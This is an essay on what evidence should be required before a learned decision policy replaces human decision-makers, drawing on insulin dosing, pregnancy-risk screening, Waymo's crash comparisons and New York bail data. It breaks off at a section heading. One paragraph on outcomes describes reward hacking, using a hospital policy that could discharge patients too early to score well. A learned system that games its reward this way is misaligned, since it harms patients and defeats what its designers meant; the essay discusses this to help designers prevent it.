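# When a Learned Decision Policy May Replace Human Decision-Makers

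## The question and a proposed rule

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted to data, that selects an action in each situation. The action may be a drug dose, a prescription renewal, a decision to release someone from custody or a driving manoeuvre. People make most of these decisions today, with the tools and workload they have, and they make errors. A hospital, court or transport operator that has a learned policy must therefore decide what evidence to require before the policy takes over. One proposed rule, adapted from clinical trials, is that the change must not lower performance for the individual compared with current practice, regardless of how much it saves or how many more people it reaches.

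### One decision on a hospital ward

Doctors on a diabetes ward set a patient's insulin dose, check the blood glucose readings that follow, and set the next dose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that recommends these doses. The system illustrates most of the field's vocabulary.

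The *state* is the information available when the decision is made. For RL-DITR, that means the patient's diagnoses, symptoms, laboratory results, medicines and glucose readings, grouped into seven periods of the day. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened next, in this case how well glucose was controlled. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, and *reinforcement learning* (RL) means learning a policy based on how much reward its sequences of actions produce. Sequences matter because tonight's dose changes the patient's state when tomorrow's decision is made.

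Somebody has to choose the reward. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) define one for a related problem, insulin drips in intensive care, where the policy can keep the drip's rate, change it or stop the drip each time a nurse measures glucose. Under their formula, the reward depends on the next reading. It peaks near 6 mmol/L, is positive between roughly 4 and 9, and penalises a reading of 2.8 about as much as one of 13.9. A clinician could reasonably weigh low readings against high ones differently. Training the policy does not resolve that disagreement, because it finds the doses that score best under whichever formula the designers chose.

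The total reward for one patient adds up the rewards after each decision, usually with later ones counting a little less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first decision, r₁ is the reward after the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one. With γ = 0.95, which Frost and Harris use in one version of their experiments, a reward ten decisions away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. The *policy value*, V, is the expected total reward if the policy makes all the decisions.

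A program can learn a video game by trying moves and losing, but learning to dose this way would mean experimenting on patients. Most reinforcement learning (RL) in healthcare is therefore *offline*, meaning that it learns only from records of past decisions (Zhao, 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*). Wang and colleagues used records of 12,981 inpatients, covering 119,941 days of treatment, to train a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose. They then trained the policy on that model instead of on people. As a safeguard, they also trained the policy to stay close to the doses that doctors had prescribed.

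A policy that only imitated the doctors would reproduce their mistakes along with their skill. RL instead searches for a policy that does better than the doctors did. The main difficulty is that where this policy departs from past practice, the records contain few patients who received what it recommends, so any estimate of its value from those records (off-policy evaluation) relies on assumptions.

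A randomised trial is more direct. Researchers divide patients into groups by chance, give one group the new treatment and the control group the standard one, and compare their outcomes. Cancer Research UK's *Randomised trials* explains that doctors might otherwise unknowingly steer sicker patients away from a new treatment. Chance allocation makes the groups as similar as possible except for the treatment, which is why, according to the University of Edinburgh, researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment.

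Wang and colleagues ran a small trial in which sixteen patients spent five days on doses guided by the system. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which is encouraging. But these patients had been admitted to hospital to have their glucose brought under control, so they would probably have improved under the ward's doctors too, and without a control group the trial cannot show by how much.

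### Advice and replacement

The doctors in that trial could accept or reject each recommended dose, and they accepted 90.2%. RL-DITR was therefore *decision support*, meaning that the policy advised and a person decided. Under *replacement*, the policy's choice takes effect without a person deciding that case. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, better-controlled randomised trial, but it also tested decision support, because doctors still reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds.

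Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, decision support software informs a clinician and is not meant "to replace or direct" the clinician's judgment. The clinician must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so a doctor's signature alone is not enough. Software for urgent decisions fails this second requirement because a clinician with no time to check a recommendation is likely to accept it, a tendency called automation bias.

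Between advice and full replacement lie several arrangements, which the same insulin dose can illustrate.

| Arrangement | What happens to tonight's dose | Does a person decide the case? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | The screen shows 12 units, and nothing happens until a doctor orders a dose | Yes |
| Action unless vetoed | A pump delivers 12 units at ten o'clock unless a doctor stops it | Only if someone looks |
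| Action with later audit | The pump delivers the dose, and a doctor reviews a sample of doses next week | No |
| Action alone | The pump delivers the dose, and nobody reviews individual doses | No |

Cases where the system acts unless a person vetoes it are hard to classify. A doctor has made the decision if she checks the dose and lets it go ahead, but not if she was asleep, and the hospital's records may look the same either way.

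Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, proposes a similar scale. The turning point is level 3, where the software moves from informing the dentist to carrying out a task the dentist has authorised, while the dentist watches and can interrupt. Higher levels rely on checkpoints and audit logs, and the highest on oversight after the fact. The scale is conceptual and nobody has validated it, but its separate grading of each function is worth keeping. An insulin system might read glucose and compute a dose unaided, yet still need a doctor's order to deliver the insulin. The label "AI-assisted" doesn't distinguish between these levels of autonomy. A systematic review of randomised trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), applies it to everything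 from dosing advice to automated insulin delivery.

The distinction affects what a trial can prove. Zhao points out that when clinicians accept, change, delay or ignore recommendations, the trial evaluates a joint policy of human and machine. Doctors in the RL-DITR trial rejected about one recommendation in ten. Those doses may have been harmless, or rejecting them may be why no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and without the doctors, patients would have received those doses. Zhao argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible the action is, so a device that injects insulin needs much stronger evidence than a screen that suggests a dose.

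### Lambert's rule

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, proposed a test for replacing human decision-makers in *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, a post listed under 2020 in the sitemap of Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. The proposal is a few sentences in a longer discussion of how governments might regulate reinforcement learning (RL). Lambert notes that clinical trials compare any new method with the current standard of care. The same standard for RL would require that moving from the present human-centred system to a data-driven one does not decrease performance "at an individual level", even if sending someone a computer is cheaper. The comparison should also be made "irrespective of access", because human doctors are expensive due to their scarcity. Lambert thinks RL has a lot to learn from medicine in other fields too.

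Lambert's rule ignores access in order to prevent computer doctors from being adopted too early. Suppose a policy doses insulin noticeably worse than a ward doctor but costs almost nothing to run. If its supporters may count the people who currently see no doctor, the policy looks like an improvement nearly everywhere that doctors are scarce, because the alternative there is no treatment. Once a health service has installed it on those grounds, wards that do have doctors can get the same software at the same low price. Lambert's rule blocks this argument by requiring the policy to match the doctor before anyone counts the savings or the extra patients. The obvious drawback is for patients with no doctor, who might gladly take the worse policy today.

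As a piece of regulation the rule is badly underspecified (to be fair, the post offers it as a sketch). With policy value as the measure of performance, one way to write it is

V(new policy) ≥ V(current practice) − m

where m is the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". Every term in that line needs a decision that Lambert does not make, and so does the question of whether an average is the right thing to compare at all.

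The policy is judged against "current practice", but human performance varies. Wang and colleagues asked fifteen physicians and RL-DITR to recommend doses for the same 40 patients, then measured how far each recommendation fell from the choice of an expert panel. RL-DITR's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. It was therefore more accurate than a doctor with two years' experience but less accurate than one with fifteen. Lambert's phrase "the current human-centred medical system" could mean the doctor who would actually have been on duty, the average doctor, or the best care that the medical system can provide.

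The outcome inside V is equally unspecified, because "performance" leaves the choice to whoever runs the comparison. That experiment measured agreement with experts, not health. Time with glucose in the target range is closer to what a patient cares about, and survival is closer still. A policy could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Read literally, "no worse" means that a change "would not decrease performance" at all (m = 0), but no finite trial can rule out every tiny loss. Researchers who want to show that a treatment is equivalent to an existing one therefore fix in advance a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance that they will still count as no worse. Lambert does not name a margin or say who should set one.

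The words "at an individual level" have at least two readings. They may mean only that the comparison concerns the care each patient receives, not how many patients the service reaches, in which case an average over patients is enough. Or they may mean that no individual should do worse. For example, ten patients in a hundred might do better under the new policy, five worse and the rest the same. If the gains and losses are similar in size, the average goes up, so the policy passes on the first reading but fails on the second because of the five who do worse. The post is drawing a contrast with cheapness and access, which fits the first reading better, though the wording allows either. The second is also much harder to check, since a patient who receives the policy's dose does not also receive the doctor's dose on the same night.

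The rule excludes cost and access, but they are hard to separate from quality. A doctor may adjust insulin once a day on the morning round, while software can respond to every glucose reading, including overnight. If the patient does better for that reason, the policy has arguably given better care, but it has also arguably just been more available than a doctor, which is a matter of access. It is unclear under the rule whether prompt attention counts as quality or access, and whether money saved on dosing may count when the hospital would spend it on nurses for the same ward.

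### The three axes

The rule sets out when a replacement may go ahead. The rest of the Interconnects post sorts uses of RL along three axes to identify which deserve more suspicion. Lambert would not forbid research at the extremes, but would ask for extra oversight or better data practices there. Lambert also suggests limiting some areas to offline RL so that systems change occasionally instead of continuously.

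One axis is how well engineers can model the thing they want to control. They know the physics of power grids, can simulate them accurately, and can remove in advance the actions that would turn the power off. The human body is harder to model because so much of its biology remains unknown.

Another axis is how closed the system is, or how far the effects of its actions spread beyond what the designers modelled. Lambert is a little unsure of this axis, calling it "closedness of abstraction" in one place and "accuracy of abstraction" in another, and admits that it resembles the question of modelling. A learned policy that runs food distribution can do far more damage than one in a smart fridge, which can ruin one household's food. Automated trading is the most extreme example. Its reward is very simple (make money), but its environment extends to everyone with a bank account and its dynamics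 are largely unknown. Lambert expected more flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in market prices.

The remaining axis is how much regulation already exists to build on. Medicine has a great deal, including the clinical trials the rule comes from. Power grids fall in between, because their status as utilities restricts some actions. Lambert expected little new regulation of trading until something goes seriously wrong.

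The rule "no worse for the individual" protects the person whose case the policy decides, but the axes also cover harm to other people. A trading policy could perform no worse than a human trader for every client and still help to set off a crash that hurts people who were never its clients. Lambert has a similar worry about transport, where fleets of autonomous vehicles might fill quiet roads that pedestrians now use, even if each passenger arrives as safely as before. The rule therefore suits insulin dosing, which affects almost no one but the patient, much better than it suits decisions about traffic or markets.

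### Policies trained in other ways

The rule does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL). A model that imitates doctors' past doses is a learned policy, and so is a risk score with a cut-off above which a court keeps someone in custody. Each determines a decision about a patient or defendant, so the same comparison with current practice applies. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper that Lambert co-wrote, describes RL as a widely used metaphor for replacing human judgment with automated decisions. It argues that companies which keep adjusting ordinary machine learning systems towards a goal are in effect doing RL by hand. Some of the examples below are policies trained without RL. The training method still affects what evidence is available, because a model that imitates doctors stays near decisions whose results are already on record,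 while one trained to outperform them will sometimes choose doses that hardly any of them gave.

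## Which human performance the policy must match

RL-DITR, the insulin system, was more accurate than junior doctors but less accurate than senior ones. So whether it has "matched doctors" depends on the *comparator*, the version of human performance that a policy has to equal.

### Five possible comparators

Researchers most often compare the policy with the average decision-maker. They take every decision a service makes over some period, add up the errors or the harm, and divide by the number of decisions. Doctors who see more patients therefore affect the average more, and decisions people made while tired or rushed count the same as any others.

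Each patient sees a particular doctor, not an average one, so the policy could instead be compared with the person who would otherwise have decided the case, such as the junior doctor on duty on a Sunday night. This comparator varies by place and time, and it does not exist for people who currently see nobody, a problem that belongs with the question of access. A stricter comparator is the best decision-maker available anywhere in the service, such as the senior diabetes specialist.

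The remaining two comparators are standards instead of people. One is a written standard of care, such as a hospital's insulin protocol, which describes what a doctor should do. An auditor can check a policy's doses against the protocol without waiting for patient outcomes, but protocols are written for ordinary cases and leave unusual ones to judgment. The other is an ideal, which the law sometimes sets. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase echoes the older offence of careless driving, defined as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A driver who meets this standard never drives drunk or while texting, but doesn't need exceptional skill.

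The choice of human benchmark can decide whether a policy qualifies. Suppose junior doctors on a ward set half the insulin doses and make 14 serious errors per 1,000 doses. Intermediate and senior doctors set a quarter of the doses each, and make 8 and 4 errors per 1,000 respectively, so the ward's average is 10. A learned policy that makes 9 errors per 1,000 would do better than the ward's average but worse than its intermediate and senior doctors.

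| Comparator | Serious errors per 1,000 doses | Does a policy with 9 errors match it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior doctor on duty tonight | 14 | Yes |
| Average over all doses | 10 | Yes |
| Intermediate doctor on duty tonight | 8 | No |
| Written protocol, followed exactly | 7 | No |
| Careful and competent doctor, never tired or rushed | 6 | No |
| Senior specialist | 4 | No |

If the policy takes over the whole ward, the error rate drops from 10 per 1,000 to 9, so the policy passes a comparison with the average. But the rate for patients who would have seen the senior doctor rises from 4 to 9. If the policy takes over only the junior doctors' doses, the ward's rate falls to 7.5. A ward that compares the policy with the average can therefore approve a change that is worse than another it could make.

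Requiring the policy to match the senior specialist has the opposite fault. The policy would fail that test, so half the patients would keep receiving doses with 14 errors per 1,000, even though they were never going to see the specialist. Comparing the policy with each doctor separately avoids both problems, but it requires the ward to know how good each doctor is.

### Why an average of doctors can mislead

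Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) try to make that comparison doctor by doctor in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*. The doctors judged whether a couple planning a pregnancy was at high risk of an abnormal birth.

A yes-or-no judgment can go wrong in two ways, so measuring its quality takes two numbers. The *true positive rate* is the share of real problems that a doctor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of couples without a problem whom the doctor flags. Accuracy alone is nearly useless here. About 5% of the pregnancies ended in an abnormal birth, so a rule that called every couple low-risk would be right almost 95% of the time and catch no problems. The doctors were right only 74% of the time because they flagged 24% of couples, accepting false alarms in order to catch some real problems.

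A learned model gives each couple a risk score and flags those whose score is above a cut-off that somebody chooses. A lower cut-off catches more problems but causes more false alarms. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The decisions of a doctor who only says yes or no give a single point on the same plot. If that point lies below the model's curve, then at some cut-off the model would catch more problems than the doctor with no more false alarms.

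Researchers often plot the average of many doctors, find it below the curve and conclude that the model is better. Feng and colleagues show that this can happen even when every doctor is exactly as good as the model. Suppose the model's curve is

true positive rate = √(false positive rate)

and two doctors both lie on it. Doctor A flags few couples, with a false positive rate of 4% and a true positive rate of 20%. Doctor B flags many, with rates of 36% and 60%. Their average is a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 40%. At a false positive rate of 20%, however, the model catches √0.20, or about 45%. The averaged point lies below the curve although neither doctor does. This always happens when doctors are spread along a curve that bends this way, because the straight line between two points on it runs underneath it (mathematicians call the general result Jensen's inequality).

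The two doctors differ in caution, not in skill. A doctor's caution depends on how bad a missed problem seems compared with a false alarm. For someone who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible, the right cut-off is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should flag any couple whose risk is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. A doctor who changes their mind about how bad each error is moves along the same ROC curve. A more skilled doctor, meaning one who is better at telling risky couples from safe ones, is on a higher curve.

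The gap between the averaged doctors and the model therefore doesn't reflect a difference in skill. But if doctors A and B see similar couples, their inconsistency does cause them to miss problems, because a single cut-off would catch 45% of problems instead of 40% for the same number of false alarms. Somebody would have to choose that cut-off for everyone, and doctor B's patients would then have a smaller chance of having a real problem caught (45% instead of 60%) in exchange for fewer false alarms.

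### Feng and colleagues' test

Comparing each doctor with the model separately avoids the averaging problem, but it leaves little data per doctor. In the records that Feng and colleagues used, the typical doctor had about 400 cases, and so only about twenty abnormal births. With a sample that small, a doctor who truly catches 28% of problems could easily appear to catch 15% or 40%.

The main test is Bayesian. It starts with almost no assumption about how often a doctor truly catches problems and raises false alarms, then uses the doctor's record to work out how probable each pair of rates is. Next, it searches the model's curve for a single cut-off that, with at least 95% probability, catches at least as many problems as the doctor and causes no more false alarms. If there is one, the model replaces the doctor at that cut-off in a simulation using old records; otherwise, the doctor stays.

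The records come from China's National Free Prepregnancy Checkups, a programme covering 31 provinces. After dropping duplicates and incomplete entries, the researchers had 1.14 million couples and 28,716 doctors. They kept the 584 doctors with more than 300 patients, who had seen 584,181 couples in total. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers used 70% of the cases to train the model and judge the doctors, and the other 30% to measure what the replacement would achieve.

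The model outperformed 269 of the 584 doctors (46.1%). When it took over those doctors' cases and the other doctors kept theirs, the true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%, both in relative terms. The doctors had flagged about 23 of every 100 pregnancies that ended in an abnormal birth, and the mixed arrangement would flag about 33. False alarms would drop from about 21 to 19 per 100 normal births.

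Matching current practice is an easy test when current practice is close to guessing. The doctors caught 23% of the problems, and flagging 21% of couples at random would have caught 21%. The model improves on the doctors but is not especially good, since it would still miss two thirds of the abnormal births.

The results also depend heavily on which side bears the burden of proof. Under a more conservative version of the test, the model replaced only 175 doctors. When the researchers reversed the burden, so that the model took over unless a doctor was clearly better, only six or seven doctors kept their cases. For roughly 300 doctors, then, the records don't show convincingly whether the doctor or the model is better, and the outcome depends on the default. Lambert's rule puts the burden on the policy, so all of these doctors would keep their cases.

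Replacement was more common among doctors who had worked only in township clinics (51.2%) than among those who had worked only in county hospitals (39.8%). Rural patients often go to township clinics, which people in China generally consider lower quality. The gap is consistent with a village couple having more to gain from the model than a couple in the county town, but there were only 43 township-only doctors. The test also selects doctors with long records more easily, because their performance can be measured more precisely. A direct analysis of performance is more informative, and it found that at the same false positive rate, county-only doctors caught a larger share of the problems than doctors who had worked in both settings, by about 1.8 percentage points. The township-only doctors caught a smaller share, but that difference could be due to chance.

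### What the test assumes

The test assumes that each doctor applies the same cut-off to every patient. A doctor who accepts more false alarms for a couple who have already lost a pregnancy violates this assumption. Feng and colleagues concede that without it, even a perfectly informed doctor could fall anywhere below the curve by weighing errors differently from case to case. They checked whether the doctors who raised more false alarms had riskier patients and found no strong evidence that they did. This is reassuring about differences between doctors, but it doesn't show that each doctor uses the same cut-off for every couple.

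The researchers also assume that the model's curve is known exactly and that doctors did not improve during the study. Both assumptions seem reasonable here, because the curve was drawn from about 175,000 cases and doctors usually didn't learn how the pregnancies turned out. The test allows for the possibility that doctors have information the model lacks.

A more awkward problem is that the data count a doctor's warning as a false alarm if the couple acts on it and the birth is normal. Doctors whose advice worked would therefore look worse than they are. The model's flags came too late to change anyone's behaviour, so the comparison could be unfair to the doctors, though the records don't show by how much.

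Because the test needs a long record to replace anyone, using it in a real clinic would also let a junior doctor with few patients keep deciding until enough cases, including mistakes, had accumulated. The researchers point out this bias in favor of junior doctors. Removing juniors sooner would protect their current patients but might leave fewer good senior doctors for later ones.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

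Driverless cars have a much larger record of real-world use than any medical policy discussed so far. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of the average human driver in the cities where it operates.

The company starts from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in those counties. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use, and leaves out freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

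Waymo next adjusts for unreported crashes. It must report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report their crashes. US government researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure accordingly. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crash rate with the one-in-200 figure would make it look twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver.

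After these adjustments, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. The injury figures by city were:

| Place | Human benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
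| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| All five | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

Most of the variation comes from the human crash rates. Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its advantage looks larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times as high. A worse robotaxi, with 2.2 injury crashes per million miles, would have fewer of them per mile than the average driver in four of these cities but more in Phoenix.

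Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers even without the correction for unreported crashes. If the correction divides the police figure by 0.68, undoing it lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo still has roughly 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, even though human crash rates are higher late at night.

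The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed Waymo crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. People fail to report many crashes that they should, so this method probably understates Waymo's advantage.

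The IIHS figures varied more across cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. According to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), the San Francisco figure may simply reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes count as police-reportable.

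No such comparison is possible for the other robotaxi companies. They must report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says safety claims therefore lack a common yardstick.

### Is the average driver the right comparator?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, objects that beating this average does not show that Waymo beats an attentive, sober driver. Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes on slower streets are generally less severe, so the roads may explain part of the difference in injuries.

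Waymo replies that its benchmark shows how its cars affect the present crash rate. Drunk drivers contribute to that rate, and they are among the drivers robotaxis may replace. The company has also studied a better driver, one who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

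This is also the main difficulty with "careful and competent" as a comparator. The average driver has a crash rate that anyone can look up, but the careful and competent driver has to be imagined or simulated. A regulator can imagine how that driver would handle specific situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and ask whether the automated car would do as well, but this tests only the situations someone has chosen to include. Another aim of the British Act is to make roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, so its safety principles have to reflect the present average as well as the ideal.

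A robotaxi can also be compared with professional drivers, since its passengers would often have taken an ordinary taxi or an Uber instead. Miller (2026) quotes a report by Impact NYC which found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller rejects this finding. Waymo points out that no public data cover both these drivers' miles and their crashes across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo's own serious-crash rate also rests on very few events. By its figures, its cars had about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. If the comparison is with drivers much safer than average, a few more or fewer crashes could change the result. Whether Waymo is safer than professional drivers seems to be an open question, and it matters more to a passenger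 than the comparison with the average driver does.

Some critics want a higher standard. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues for one in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Streetsblog USA calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but too low, and prefers to compare robotaxis with public transport, whose riders die at a tenth the rate of drivers. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good argument if the cars are safer everywhere they drive, which an average cannot show.

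### The freeway ban in California

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026).

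Waymo had known about the problem for months. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in four cities and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after its software failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps in April and May. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault. The company has also suspended freeway rides in other states, but its cars still run on ordinary streets.

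The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmark because its cars have driven too few miles there to compare, so the figure is not evidence about freeway driving. Even a crash benchmark that included freeways would have missed the construction-zone incidents if, as the company says, they caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

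A careful and competent driver does not enter a marked closure where people are working, so the cars fail that comparison whatever their average performance. The DMV's stated reasons were closer to this kind of standard, since they concerned what the cars did, not how often human drivers do the same thing. There is a reasonable case for this standard because different people make different mistakes, while every Waymo car runs much the same software. A fault that sends one car into a construction zone can also send in the two behind it, and it will recur until an engineer fixes it.

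The ban may still put some passengers at greater risk. Some people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway will now travel with a human driver, and nobody knows which is more likely to crash there. The DMV can defend the ban as a response to a known hazard, but no published comparison shows that the ban makes freeway passengers safer overall.

Evaluators who compare a policy with the average therefore also need to check how it performs in particular situations. On the insulin ward, they might compare the policy with doctors separately for patients with kidney failure and for patients who have stopped eating. A policy could do better than the doctors overall and still dose one of these groups dangerously.

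### When people get better tools

Current practice means people using the tools they have now, but those tools are improving. Human drivers are getting automatic emergency braking, and doctors may get a protocol on their screens or even the policy itself as an adviser. Lambert's rule does not specify whether the policy must match how well people performed when it was first tested or how well they perform when it replaces them.

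For Waymo, the choice of human benchmark makes little difference so far. By Waymo's account, emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front, and rear-end crashes are about a quarter of the total. If no human driver had emergency braking and then all of them got it, the human rate would fall by about an eighth, from 3.77 to 3.3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo also cites, the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

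When the policy is only slightly better than people, the result can depend on when they are compared. On the invented ward, the policy makes 9 errors per 1,000 doses and the doctors make 10. If a simple on-screen protocol cut the junior doctors' errors from 14 to 10, the ward's average would fall to 8 and the policy would no longer pass. The protocol might also be cheaper to install. Comparing the policy with doctors who lack the protocol would credit the policy with an improvement that the ward could have got from the protocol.

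The fairest comparator is probably the human service that patients would otherwise get while the policy runs. That includes tools the hospital has already bought or could easily introduce, but not every improvement someone can imagine. Developers could reasonably object if the comparator changed during a trial, so the hospital should set it before the trial starts and review it when the policy comes up for renewal.

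Human performance can also get worse by the time a policy is due for renewal. If a policy sets every insulin dose on a ward for ten years, the doctors there will have had little practice at setting doses, and the policy may easily outperform them even if it has not improved. Before adopting the policy, the hospital would need to record how well its doctors performed and use that performance as the minimum standard in later reviews.

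## Which outcomes are compared

An insulin policy might keep glucose in range for more hours a day than a ward's doctors do, but also cause more episodes of dangerously low glucose. A hospital cannot apply Lambert's rule to such a policy until someone decides which outcomes count and how much.

### The reward and the real aim

Developers train a policy on a reward, which usually stands in for something they care about more but cannot measure as easily. Zhao discusses the usual choices of reward in hospitals. Death matters a great deal, but most patients survive, so the records contain few deaths to learn from, and death rates also depend on how ill the patients were. Length of stay appears in every record, but a policy can shorten it by sending patients home too early. Adherence, meaning whether patients take their medicine, can rise even when the medicine doesn't help them.

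Adjusting the reward solves only part of the problem. Suppose a policy loses one point for every day a patient spends in hospital. It scores best by discharging everyone immediately, so the developers add a ten-point penalty for any patient who returns within 30 days. The policy still loses no points if a patient returns on day 31 or dies at home. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a policy earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. Zhao advises designers not to rely on large penalties to prevent actions a policy must never take, because a trained policy can still take them if the reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty. Blocking those actions outright is safer.

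RL-DITR's comparison with physicians measured agreement with experts, which can be scored without waiting for patient outcomes. But under this measure, a policy scores higher when it copies the experts' mistakes and lower when it correctly departs from them.

The period over which the reward is added up matters too. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid obstacles. If it plans only a moment ahead, it may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign. If it plans many miles ahead, it may learn to drive well below the speed limit to save fuel, which annoys other drivers and may cause accidents.

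### Bail in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known comparison of a learned policy with human decision-makers, examines whether a model could make that choice better. The researchers used records from New York City to train a model that combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

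New York suits this test. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges there base the pretrial decision on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. A judge passing sentence would also have to consider punishment and deterrence, which no forecast of behaviour covers.

In one simulation, the model either reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. A court cannot have both gains in full. If it now jails 250 of every 1,000 defendants and 100 of those it releases commit crimes, it could keep jailing 250 and cut the 100 to about 75, or accept the 100 and jail only about 145. Which is better depends on how bad a crime is compared with a spell in jail, and the model doesn't measure that.

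"Crime" is also a slightly misleading word for what the model reduced. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, reports that the main measure was failure to appear. People who read that crime fell by a quarter probably think of burglaries, not missed court dates. Missed court dates are still a reasonable measure because courts record nearly all of them, whereas victims don't report many crimes, and the number of rearrests depends partly on how many police officers are around. The researchers had to choose between an outcome that courts measure well and one that the public cares about more.

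The model's advantage came largely from consistency. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at almost the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and be harsh on low-risk people accused of serious ones.

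A second model, which the researchers trained only to predict the judges' decisions, also reduced crime more than the judges did. A model that imitates judges reproduces the errors they share, such as giving too much weight to the current charge, but not the errors that vary from day to day. Imitation can therefore improve on the average judge, though measuring how often the model agrees with judges can't show whether it has.

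### Outcomes that nobody observed

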